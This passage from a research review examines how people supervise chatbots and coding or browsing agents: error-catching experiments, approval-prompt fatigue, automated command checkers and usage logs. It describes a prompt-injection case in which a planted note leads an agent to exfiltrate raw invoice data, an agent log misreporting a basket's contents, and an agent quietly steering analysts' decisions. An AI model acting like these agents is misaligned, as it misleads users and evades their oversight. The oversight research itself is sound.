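People are better at rejecting a chatbot's errors on subjects they know something about. Jones and colleagues looked at each student's first conversation in the first two experiments, which always concerned a question the student felt sure about. When the chatbot disagreed with the student, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it argued for the truth and 57% of the time if it argued for a falsehood. On the questions students were least sure about, it was equally persuasive either way. People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, where they are least able to reject errors.

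In Yazan's experiment, people who considered themselves familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers about it. People who knew more about chatbots and AI did better when the chatbot was wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee agents record their own answers first. All the students in Jones's experiments did this before seeing the advisor's answers, and many still changed a correct answer. The step may have helped somewhat, since the experiments had no comparison group that skipped it, but it was clearly not enough to prevent these changes.

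Feedback had a much larger effect. In the third experiment, the advisor was either right or wrong on all four earlier questions, and half the students learned the correct answer after each one. The figures below show how many of the students who had conversations accepted the wrong answer to the fifth question.

| Advisor's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
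| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the advisor's record made no statistically significant difference. With feedback, students learned to distrust a bad advisor and trust a good one, but two-thirds of those with a good advisor then followed its first wrong answer. This resembles the complacency described in automation research, and it appeared after only four correct answers. A chatbot's user gets this kind of feedback when a failure is visible, but an error the user never notices doesn't change their trust.

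People's opinions of a chatbot can also differ from how they use it. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, students rated the always-wrong advisor as mistaken more often than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But on the final question, they adopted its answer 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the always-right advisor.

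## Experiments on people supervising agents

In the chat experiments, the error was in a short reply. When an agent does the work, the error may be in a file it has already changed, one step of a long trace, or a command waiting for approval. Experiments have tested people on errors in all three places. The results vary widely, partly because the tasks differ and partly because some errors were much harder to see than others.

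### Silent defects in finished code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The researchers had the agent deliver correct code in two tasks, a silent defect in two and a visible failure in two. The agent wrote directly into the file, and participants could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could submit their work only when it passed an automatic check, and the researchers warned them in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

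In one task, the code had to add up members' charges, refunds and cancellations. The silent defect was that the code treated a refund as a cancellation, ignoring it instead of subtracting it. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the mistake. To find it, a participant had to either enter a charge and an equal refund for the same member and notice that the balance was not zero, or spot the faulty line by reading the code.

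Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were usable results, or 39%. The refund defect was the easiest, and 9 of 12 people fixed it. The hardest, which only 1 of 12 people fixed, was in code that merged overlapping class times. The code used "less than or equal to" where the task required "less than", so it also merged back-to-back classes.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory check, but what they did often could not have revealed the defect. In 23 cases, they only did something generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its work without saying what to look for. In 40 cases, they looked into a risk specific to the task, and 35 of these checks produced evidence of the defect. Five participants did not recognise what that evidence meant, and four recognised the defect but failed to repair it. The other 26 repaired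 it, as did two people who found the defect in other ways. A manager who counted how often reviewers ran tests or asked questions would have rated nearly all of this work as checked.

Participants' confidence also didn't separate the good reviews from the bad ones. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where a silent defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better guide, with participants spending an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap doesn't prove that slower checking would have caught more defects.

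Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

After three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had performed. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they recognised more of the defects. Every participant received feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

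The researchers also expected a visible failure to make people more careful with whatever the agent delivered next. Overall, however, participants caught about 39% of silent defects before they had seen a visible failure and 40% afterwards. Timing may matter, since participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

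If this result is real, a single success is enough to undo the effect of a warning. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and two more repairs would have raised the rate from 9% to 27%. The researchers call the difference suggestive rather than conclusive, although it remained after they adjusted for task difficulty.

### Errors in a trace

A person who returns to a finished run may have only an answer and a record of how the agent reached it, with no code to test. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how to present that record, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its ordinary display shows the plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions and screenshots.

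In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with this ordinary display. The agent made the errors itself. One task asked how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, the log listed three items in a shopping basket that held two, and the participant believed the log. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final result.

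For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand:

- The **flowchart** showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes in the order they happened.
- The **citation** display gave a short written account of the answer and the process, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The **specification** display listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked, and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum membership did not need to cover guests.

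Participants judged three finished answers with each display, two wrong and one right. The full trace remained available.

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each display also had its own tasks, so some of the difference may come from easier questions. The ranking is still plausible, because the participants' explanations show how the flowchart could mislead them.

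When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But a sensible plan can still produce a wrong answer if the agent carries out one step badly. For example, it may open the right page on the right website but fail to scroll down to the relevant section. In a flowchart, a box labelled "find the child's ticket price" looks the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it. Participants were reassured about the plan when the steps matched what they would have done themselves, but this comparison didn't test the result.

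A trace also covers only what the agent looked at, so the record may look fine even if the agent missed a better source. One participant complained that "we can only validate by the path they go through". Another said that only the specification display showed what the agent could not find.

Participants still wanted to see the process, and some found the specification confusing without it. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification display, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation display. Seeing the process was useful, since some found real errors by noticing that the agent had skipped a step.

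The final interface therefore kept the full trace and added a list of requirements and assumptions, each linked to highlighted evidence. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong, and participants could use the web freely.

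Participants' overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new interface, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful improvement. Their published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole gain came from right answers. Participants wrongly rejected two of these with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

When participants found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 seconds with the ordinary trace. When they missed one, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 without it. Both differences are imprecise because the study had so few participants. The data are compatible with no time saved, and the statistical interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero.

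The green ticks may explain the misplaced confidence. When the agent's trace wrongly reported that a requirement was met, the researchers ticked that requirement, as software relying on the trace would probably do. The list looked like an independent check but repeated the agent's mistake. Participants also tended to verify the easy things, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Visible evidence seems to have increased their trust, as the mere presence of links did for some people in the chat experiments.

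### A dangerous command among routine prompts

An approval prompt gives people a chance to prevent an error that a trace would only help them find afterwards. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on such prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

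Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, caught the command. Anthropic's auto mode, which checks each tool call before it runs and either allows or blocks it, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

The checker blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker missed, or about 5%, so the other 110 got past both. Sending every command through both would have stopped 943, only 6 more than the checker stopped alone. That calculation assumes people are answering a stream of routine prompts. Someone who saw only a few difficult cases might do better.

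The experiment also measured approval fatigue, the decline in attention from answering many approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) had already given this as a reason for building the checker. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, an average of about 5 dangerous commands would run before a tester blocked one early in a session, compared with about 19 later on.

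Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even at the start. Many people may never read the prompts closely. In the usability test in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 agent users said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button simply to dismiss them. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described both becoming less careful over time and skipping reviews when they were in a hurry.

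The fall from 17% to 5% may also overstate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, or how many testers had answered 50 prompts before seeing it. If testers who clicked quickly also got through more prompts, the group that saw it late would have contained a larger share of careless people from the beginning.

Anthropic also had an interest in this result, because it was testing its own product and published the comparison while announcing that the product would become the default. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. An engineer who could lose a real database might read more carefully, although people who know they are being evaluated might also take more care than usual.

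The testers' level of expertise is also unclear. The text describes them as "professional testers", but a chart caption quoted in Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes them as "paid developers". A person who can't read a shell command (an instruction typed directly to the computer) can't judge whether it is dangerous. The article gives no examples of the commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was.

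The most important omission is how many harmless commands the checker blocked or the testers refused in this experiment, which Anthropic does not report. A checker that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless. *Measuring the Permission Gate* quotes an earlier company figure that the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in real traffic. If that rate still held, indiscriminate blocking could not explain the 89%. But the company has since changed the checker, and the two figures come from different sets of commands.

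Even so, these weaknesses cannot easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points. Willison stresses that 11% of the commands would still have got through, but he accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that people who answer many routine prompts miss most of the rare dangerous ones. A checker's advantage over people in ordinary work depends on the errors it makes there.

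### When people do better with prompts

People who see bad requests often, and who know their task is to judge them, catch far more of them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Players knew it was a test, and about 34% of the commands were threats. Across about 409,000 decisions, the average player missed one threat in three. False blocks also matter, because about 35% of players caught every threat but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

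Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who decided whether to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven actions.

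That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, but the two figures measure different things. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language and were too few to tire anyone much. Some of the approvals also probably reflect what people wanted rather than a lapse of attention, since an unrequested action may still be welcome. In the same group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, while 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling.

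Yan also tried to reduce the number of prompts. In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed ten to the person, including all seven unrequested ones. People in this group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, slightly fewer than those who saw all 18 prompts. A third group set standing rules beforehand ("allow", "ask" or "never"). They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, but approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were then asked about, and blocked only about 40% overall. Yan added people to this group after random assignment ended, which somewhat weakens the comparison. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so this feeling did not indicate how much they had let through.

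Another approach is to show more in each permission prompt. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a document leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and then ask permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable. The request is wrong because of the copying several steps earlier, which an ordinary prompt does not show.

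Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, with one of four kinds of prompt. The plain prompt gave a short description of the action. The second kind added the action's exact inputs. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log in time order. The fourth had the same information as the third, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined consequence (for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows), without stating whether this broke the user's instructions.

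| Prompt | Bad requests among those judged | Bad requests stopped | Acceptable requests wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: command prompt | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan: every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Yan: only actions a model passed on | 7 of 18 (7 of 10 prompts) | 53.9% | 3.1% |
| Hossain: plain description | Half | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain: exact inputs | Half | 56.7% | 10.0% |
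| Hossain: instructions and full log | Half | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| Hossain: stated consequence | Half | 75.8% | 14.2% |

Most of the improvement in this experiment came from giving people more information. After adjustment, stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by about 8 percentage points compared with the log, but this benefit is uncertain because the plausible range ran from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people wrongly approved 7 of 30 requests with each display. One sentence about the outcome may not be enough to explain such a chain.

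More information also took longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the plain prompt, 39 with the log and 33 with the stated consequence. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take about 55 minutes. Participants made only 12 decisions in a session of about 20 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether they would still read the details after 50 decisions. Prompts this detailed probably make sense only for a small number of actions.

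### Differences between the settings and between the tasks

These experiments do not show that people are generally worse at checking agents than at checking chat replies, because the failure rates overlap and the experiments differ in almost every other way. In the general-knowledge and medical chat experiments, people accepted 52% to 83% of wrong answers. With agents, people left 61% of silent defects unfixed, accepted 46% of wrong answers in the final trace study, and approved 86% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test.

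Much of the variation comes from the task. Programmers fixed between 8% and 75% of silent defects, depending only on which defect they faced, and that range is wider than the gap between the chat results and most of the agent results. How many errors people expect may also matter, as the contrast between Wauters's players and Anthropic's testers suggests. The high share of wrong replies in most of the chat experiments may have helped people there too.

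People share some weaknesses when supervising agents and when using chatbots. A plausible chatbot explanation or list of an agent's steps makes them less suspicious, and a record of correct work can too. In the chat experiment by Jones and colleagues, two-thirds of the students followed the advisor's first wrong answer after four right ones, and the programmers may have relaxed after a single correct task.

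People also defer to agents when there is no right answer. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 professional analysts to study a dataset with a coding agent and recommend a policy. For each main decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

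Both options were defensible, so this experiment measures deference rather than missed errors. It still matters for oversight because the agent's influence was hard to see afterwards. More than half of the analysts considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. Someone who later read these explanations would think the analysts had made the choices themselves, although a coin flip had largely determined them.

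The setting probably matters most through its effect on people's attention. People usually read a chat reply as part of the task, while an approval prompt interrupts something else, and refusing it may hold up the work. Anthropic reports that in real use, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. This fits the idea that people think more about a proposal concerning their goal than about another routine command, though plans may simply be wrong more often.

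Nobody has shown the same fall in attention over 50 chat replies. Most of the chat experiments asked people for five to eight judgements, too few to test for it. Long chats might tire people in the same way, which would mean that the fall comes from the number of checks rather than from using an agent. But people are much more likely to face a large number of checks when they use agents.

Second, the setting affects the evidence people can use to find errors. An agent spreads this evidence over many steps, as in the invoice example, but often also produces something a person can test. Anyone who thought of the right example could have exposed the refund defect in seconds, whereas a reader who doubts a medical answer has to find a trustworthy source. This advantage is partly due to the task, because a person can also copy code out of a chat and run it.

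### The same people with both kinds of tool

To separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the task, an experiment would have to give the same people equivalent errors in chat replies and in an agent's work. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. In that study, 20 students used both GitHub Copilot, which offered chat and code suggestions, and OpenHands, an autonomous coding agent. The students already used Copilot regularly but had never used a coding agent. Each worked for 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, on the same type of problem.

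The students solved 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. Correct solutions took an average of 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with Copilot. The total with the agent was 27.9 minutes when the time it worked alone is included, so the students did not finish sooner, but they were free to do something else for about half of that time.

The students also checked the code differently with each tool. They always ran Copilot's code themselves, but they tended to ask the agent to run the code and explain what it had changed, so more of their evidence came from the system they were checking. One asked the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, which a Copilot user would have had to consider before making the edit. Of the students, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, although this preference was not statistically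 significant. One said that Copilot's bad code and errors helped them understand the changes.

These results suggest that an agent can improve the work while leaving the person with a weaker grasp of it. They can't show whether the students became worse at finding errors, because Chen and colleagues planted none and did not measure how many students who handed in a wrong solution believed it was right. The students were also new to agents, used a 2025 model, and had only one task to attend to while the agent worked.

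## Usage records: how closely people watch chats and agents

Usage records, the logs companies keep of how people use their products, cover far more people than the experiments do, and those people are doing their own work. But nobody has marked the errors in these records, so researchers can see when someone questioned a reply or stopped an agent, but not how often they should have. Most published figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which studied their own products and used AI models to sort the transcripts.

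### Signs of checking in chats

Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations on the company's chat website, Claude.ai, from one week in January 2026. A model screened each conversation for 11 user behaviours chosen as signs of skilled use. Three of these are forms of checking. In 20.3% of conversations, users noticed that Claude might be missing context. They questioned its reasoning in 15.8% and checked facts in 8.7%.

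In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced a finished product such as code, a document or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations gave more direction but checked less.

| What the user did | With a finished product | Without one | Difference in points, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | 64.0% | 49.3% | +14.7 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | 94.1% | 84.5% | +9.7 |
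| Identified missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | 5.5% | 9.2% | −3.7 |
| Questioned the reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% | −3.1 |

The differences in checking are only a few percentage points, but fact-checking was already rare, and its rate was about 40% lower when there was a finished product.

Anthropic suggests three explanations. People may treat work that looks finished as finished. They may be making things for which facts matter less, such as a page layout rather than a legal analysis. Or they may check outside the chat, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague, which the transcript doesn't record. The first explanation would mean that more errors get through, while the third could mean that fewer do, because running code can reveal an error that rereading it would not. The third is plausible at least for code. Programmers in the experiment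 by Dissanayake and colleagues nearly always did some extra checking, although much of it could not have exposed the defect.

Early exits from the conversation don't explain the lower rates, because people who received a finished product refined it more often than others did. Across the whole sample, users who refined the work were more likely to question Claude's reasoning than those who did not (17.9% versus 3.2%). People who received a finished product should therefore have questioned the reasoning more, but they questioned it less.

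Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, so the data leaves out anyone who accepted a wrong first answer and closed the window. Checking may therefore be rarer in chats as a whole than these figures suggest. But the figures also miss users who silently compare a reply with what they already know.

### Longer tasks and human feedback

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing work with and without a person's feedback. It uses a million chats from November 2025 and a million requests sent through Anthropic's programming interface (API), which lets a company's own software call the model. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person working alone and whether the attempt had succeeded.

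Longer tasks failed more often in both groups. Through the API, success fell from around 60% on tasks under an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more. A straight line fitted to the API data reaches 50% success at 3.5 hours, while the line for chat falls much more slowly and reaches 50% at about 19 hours.

Appel and colleagues suggest that a conversation breaks a long task into smaller steps and lets the user correct course after each one. This fits the delay formula, because reviewing every step keeps the delay short. If this feedback explained the whole gap, it would let people use the model for tasks more than five times as long.

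The true effect of feedback is probably smaller, or at least much less certain, because people choose which tasks to bring to each product and tend to avoid those they expect to fail. Chat users may choose tasks that benefit from discussion, while businesses choose tasks they can automate. The two lines therefore cover different work, even when the estimated human time is the same.

The 19-hour figure is also an extrapolation, and a small change in the slope would change it a lot. As an invented example, if success starts at 69% and falls by one percentage point per hour, it reaches 50% at 19 hours. If it fell by 0.8 points per hour, it would reach 50% at almost 24 hours, and if it fell by 1.25 points, at about 15.

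The measure of success is Claude's own assessment, according to Anthropic's summary, *New building blocks for understanding AI use* (2026). This measure also has a weakness, since a model that reads only the transcript can miss a silent error, just as a person can. A failed chat might even look successful if the user thanks Claude for a wrong answer.

The API sample contains only single exchanges of one request and one response, so it leaves out the feedback an agent gets when it runs its code, reads the error message and tries again. The comparison supports the idea that feedback helps with long tasks, but it can't show how much of that feedback has to come from a person.

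A later edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, with data from spring 2026, reports that the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. The first figure includes some sessions in Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, so it doesn't cover chat alone.

The requests were similar, but across all kinds of output, people left more decisions to Claude in Claude Code. About two-thirds of that difference came from delegating more of the same tasks. A person who reads only the final article, however carefully, can't correct a mistake before Claude writes the rest.

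### Approvals and interruptions in agent runs

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* shows how people's supervision of Claude Code varies with experience. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 used it in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between a person's prompt and its next stop.

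Anthropic's interpretation is that people change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input, and that its default settings pushed new users towards approving each action.

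The comparison may also reflect differences between users rather than changes in the same users over time. The auto-approval and interruption data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a user had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start, and more experienced at directing one.

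A higher rate of interruption per turn also does not necessarily mean closer watching. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, Anthropic found that a novice's prompt set off about 5 actions, compared with 12 for an expert's. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not experience with Claude Code. But if experienced users' turns are longer by a similar factor, their interruptions per action have fallen, because their rate per turn less than doubled.

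Many interruptions are unrelated to errors. In a sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, people had received enough help to continue by themselves, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. If these shares also hold for experienced users, those users supply context or corrections during a run in only about 3% of turns.

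Human involvement was lower on harder tasks. Some human involvement appeared in 87% of API tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of those on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Some customers may also review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The difference still makes sense, because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

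### When the agent asks, and when people object

An agent can also bring a person's attention back to its work by asking a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). It stopped to clarify a vague request in 13% of cases and to get approval for an action in 11%. These questions help when the model has some sign that it is uncertain, but they won't reveal errors that give it no such sign.

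Independent records suggest that such questions are less common. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs, with data up to September 2026. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote.

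Different definitions may explain part of the disagreement. Anthropic counts gathering test results and requesting passwords as reasons for stopping, which a stricter count of clarifying questions might exclude. Developers who publish their logs may also give clearer instructions than most people. Until someone applies the same definition to both sets of records, agents' questions seem a weak substitute for human attention.

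Users objected much more often after the agent had stopped than while it was working. About 46% of their prompts corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Most of the visible oversight in these sessions therefore came from users responding to finished output, as they do in a chat, but by then the agent might already have changed files.

Comparing this 46% with the 15.8% of chats in which people questioned Claude's reasoning doesn't show that people watch agents more closely, because the first figure counts prompts and the second counts whole conversations. The agent figure also includes reports of visible failures, such as a program that won't start, which people can notice without watching closely.

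People who object often can still miss less visible errors. Users objected about equally often whether the agent wrote nearly all of the saved code or only part of it. Yet an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly all of it, and 0.15 when the person and the agent wrote it together. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the objections did not remove all of the extra weaknesses.

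### What the approval rate can show

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. The Flowhat blog's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026) gives an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. If the two figures are comparable, the refusal rate fell from 7% to 3%.

Many people may click through without reading, which is how Anthropic interprets the high approval rate, but the rate alone can't show this. If 97 of every 100 requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex, which assesses every request it receives, approves about 99%. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of inattention, because most of them approved a clearly dangerous command.

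The 39% rejection rate for plans isn't a rate of detected errors, because people may reject a sound plan when they want something else. It does show that people often disagree with the agent about what to do. This fits Anthropic's study of about 400,000 sessions, in which people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Permission prompts usually concern how to carry out the plan, which people mostly leave to the agent.

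Many actions never produce a permission prompt. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules with much the same effect, such as allowing every Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. An approval rate calculated only from the remaining prompts does not count these decisions to skip prompts.

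OpenAI has seen similar behaviour among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" allowed every command that began with "python". In an illustrative snapshot they give of 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area where Codex could act freely, and the other 720 would have needed a person's approval under manual settings. With the automated reviewer, three led to a question for the user.

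Automated checking is now the default for many of Anthropic's customers as well. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have used it in place of routine prompts. Anthropic supported the change by citing lower measured rates of unintended harm, and in October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Anthropic employees told Willison that almost everyone at the company was already using automated checking. The 97% figure therefore describes a form of oversight that fewer people now use.

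People who no longer have to answer prompts can also run more agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of Codex users had three or more agents working at once at some point each week. Each extra agent further divides the person's attention, which makes complacency more likely.

### Better monitoring or less checking

The usage records could mean that experienced users have learned when an agent needs attention, or that they have stopped checking most of what it does.

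Some evidence supports the first reading. When a Claude Code session ran into trouble, it still ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time if the user was an expert in the task and 4% of the time if the user was a novice. Experts did better even though they let the agent do more between prompts. However, a model rated expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify and whether they corrected it, so people who checked well were more likely to be rated as experts.

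More experienced chat users also tend to get better results. In Anthropic's *Economic Index report: Learning curves* (2026), people who had joined at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 points higher than newer users, or about 3 points higher on the same kinds of task. Claude again judged success, and people with poor results may have left before six months. The longer-term users were less likely to hand over a whole task and more likely to work through it with Claude. In Claude Code, more experienced users were more likely to stop approving individual actions, but the chat results suggest that experience doesn't make people less involved in every setting.

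Other evidence favours the second reading, at least for individual actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or other worrying practices did this more often than other developers.

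"At least one type" is a low threshold, and it could include harmless actions such as reading a project file. The survey also relies on self-reported habits. But unlike the company records, it covers both code and actions for the same people, and its results show that people who are careful with one aren't always careful with the other.

Finished code may also get less human review when an agent writes it. When developers want to add code to a shared project, they usually open a pull request, which others can review before accepting it. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) compared agents' pull requests with people's on GitHub, a website that hosts such projects. After adjusting for size, tests and the popularity of the project, it found that the odds of human review were 64% lower for agents' requests. If a person's request had a 72% chance of review, a comparable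 request from an agent would have about a 49% chance. However, a developer may have read the agent's code before opening the request, which GitHub would not record.

People seem to have kept much of their attention on plans and results and given less to the individual actions in between. This is sensible for many coding tasks, because a person can test and reverse the result. It works badly for actions that leave no trace in the plan or the finished code, such as a command that sends a password elsewhere or deletes a file outside the project.

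To find out whether experienced users catch more errors, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and link their behaviour to errors identified independently.

| What to measure, on similar tasks | If monitoring improves with experience | If checking declines |
|---|---|---|
| Known errors that the user stops during the run | Larger share | Smaller share |
| Steps between an error and the interruption | Fewer | More |
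| Interruptions when nothing is wrong | Smaller share | No clear prediction |
| Errors that surface after the user accepts the work | Fewer | More |
| How often the user opens the trace or changed files | More often, or at better moments | Less often, even when something is wrong |

The first measure is the most direct because it is d itself. It requires planted errors or state checks, since users can only report errors that somebody noticed. Counting interruptions per action as well as per turn would be easier, and Anthropic could probably do it with the logs it already has.

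The change of default in August also made it possible to study this. It reached individual and team plans first, while large organisations on Enterprise plans kept the old default for a time. Anthropic could compare how often each group interrupted the agent and how often they later undid its work, before and after 14 August. The comparison would not fully isolate human attention, because the change removed prompts but also added an automated checker. Still, if people had been relying on prompts to follow the agent's work, they might interrupt less once the prompts disappeared. Baumann and colleagues found a stable interruption rate, but their records end too soon after the change to answer the question.

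## Transcripts and interviews: which agent errors developers notice

Usage records show how often people object to an agent's work, but learning what they object to requires reading the transcripts. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 that software developers had published alongside their code. About three-fifths took place in code editors such as Cursor, and the rest on the command line, where developers type requests in a text window. The sessions include 5,785 from an early release of SWE-chat, the collection by Baumann and colleagues, so the two studies overlap.

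Tang and colleagues looked for breakdowns that became visible because the developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. They call each one an episode.

### How a model found the episodes

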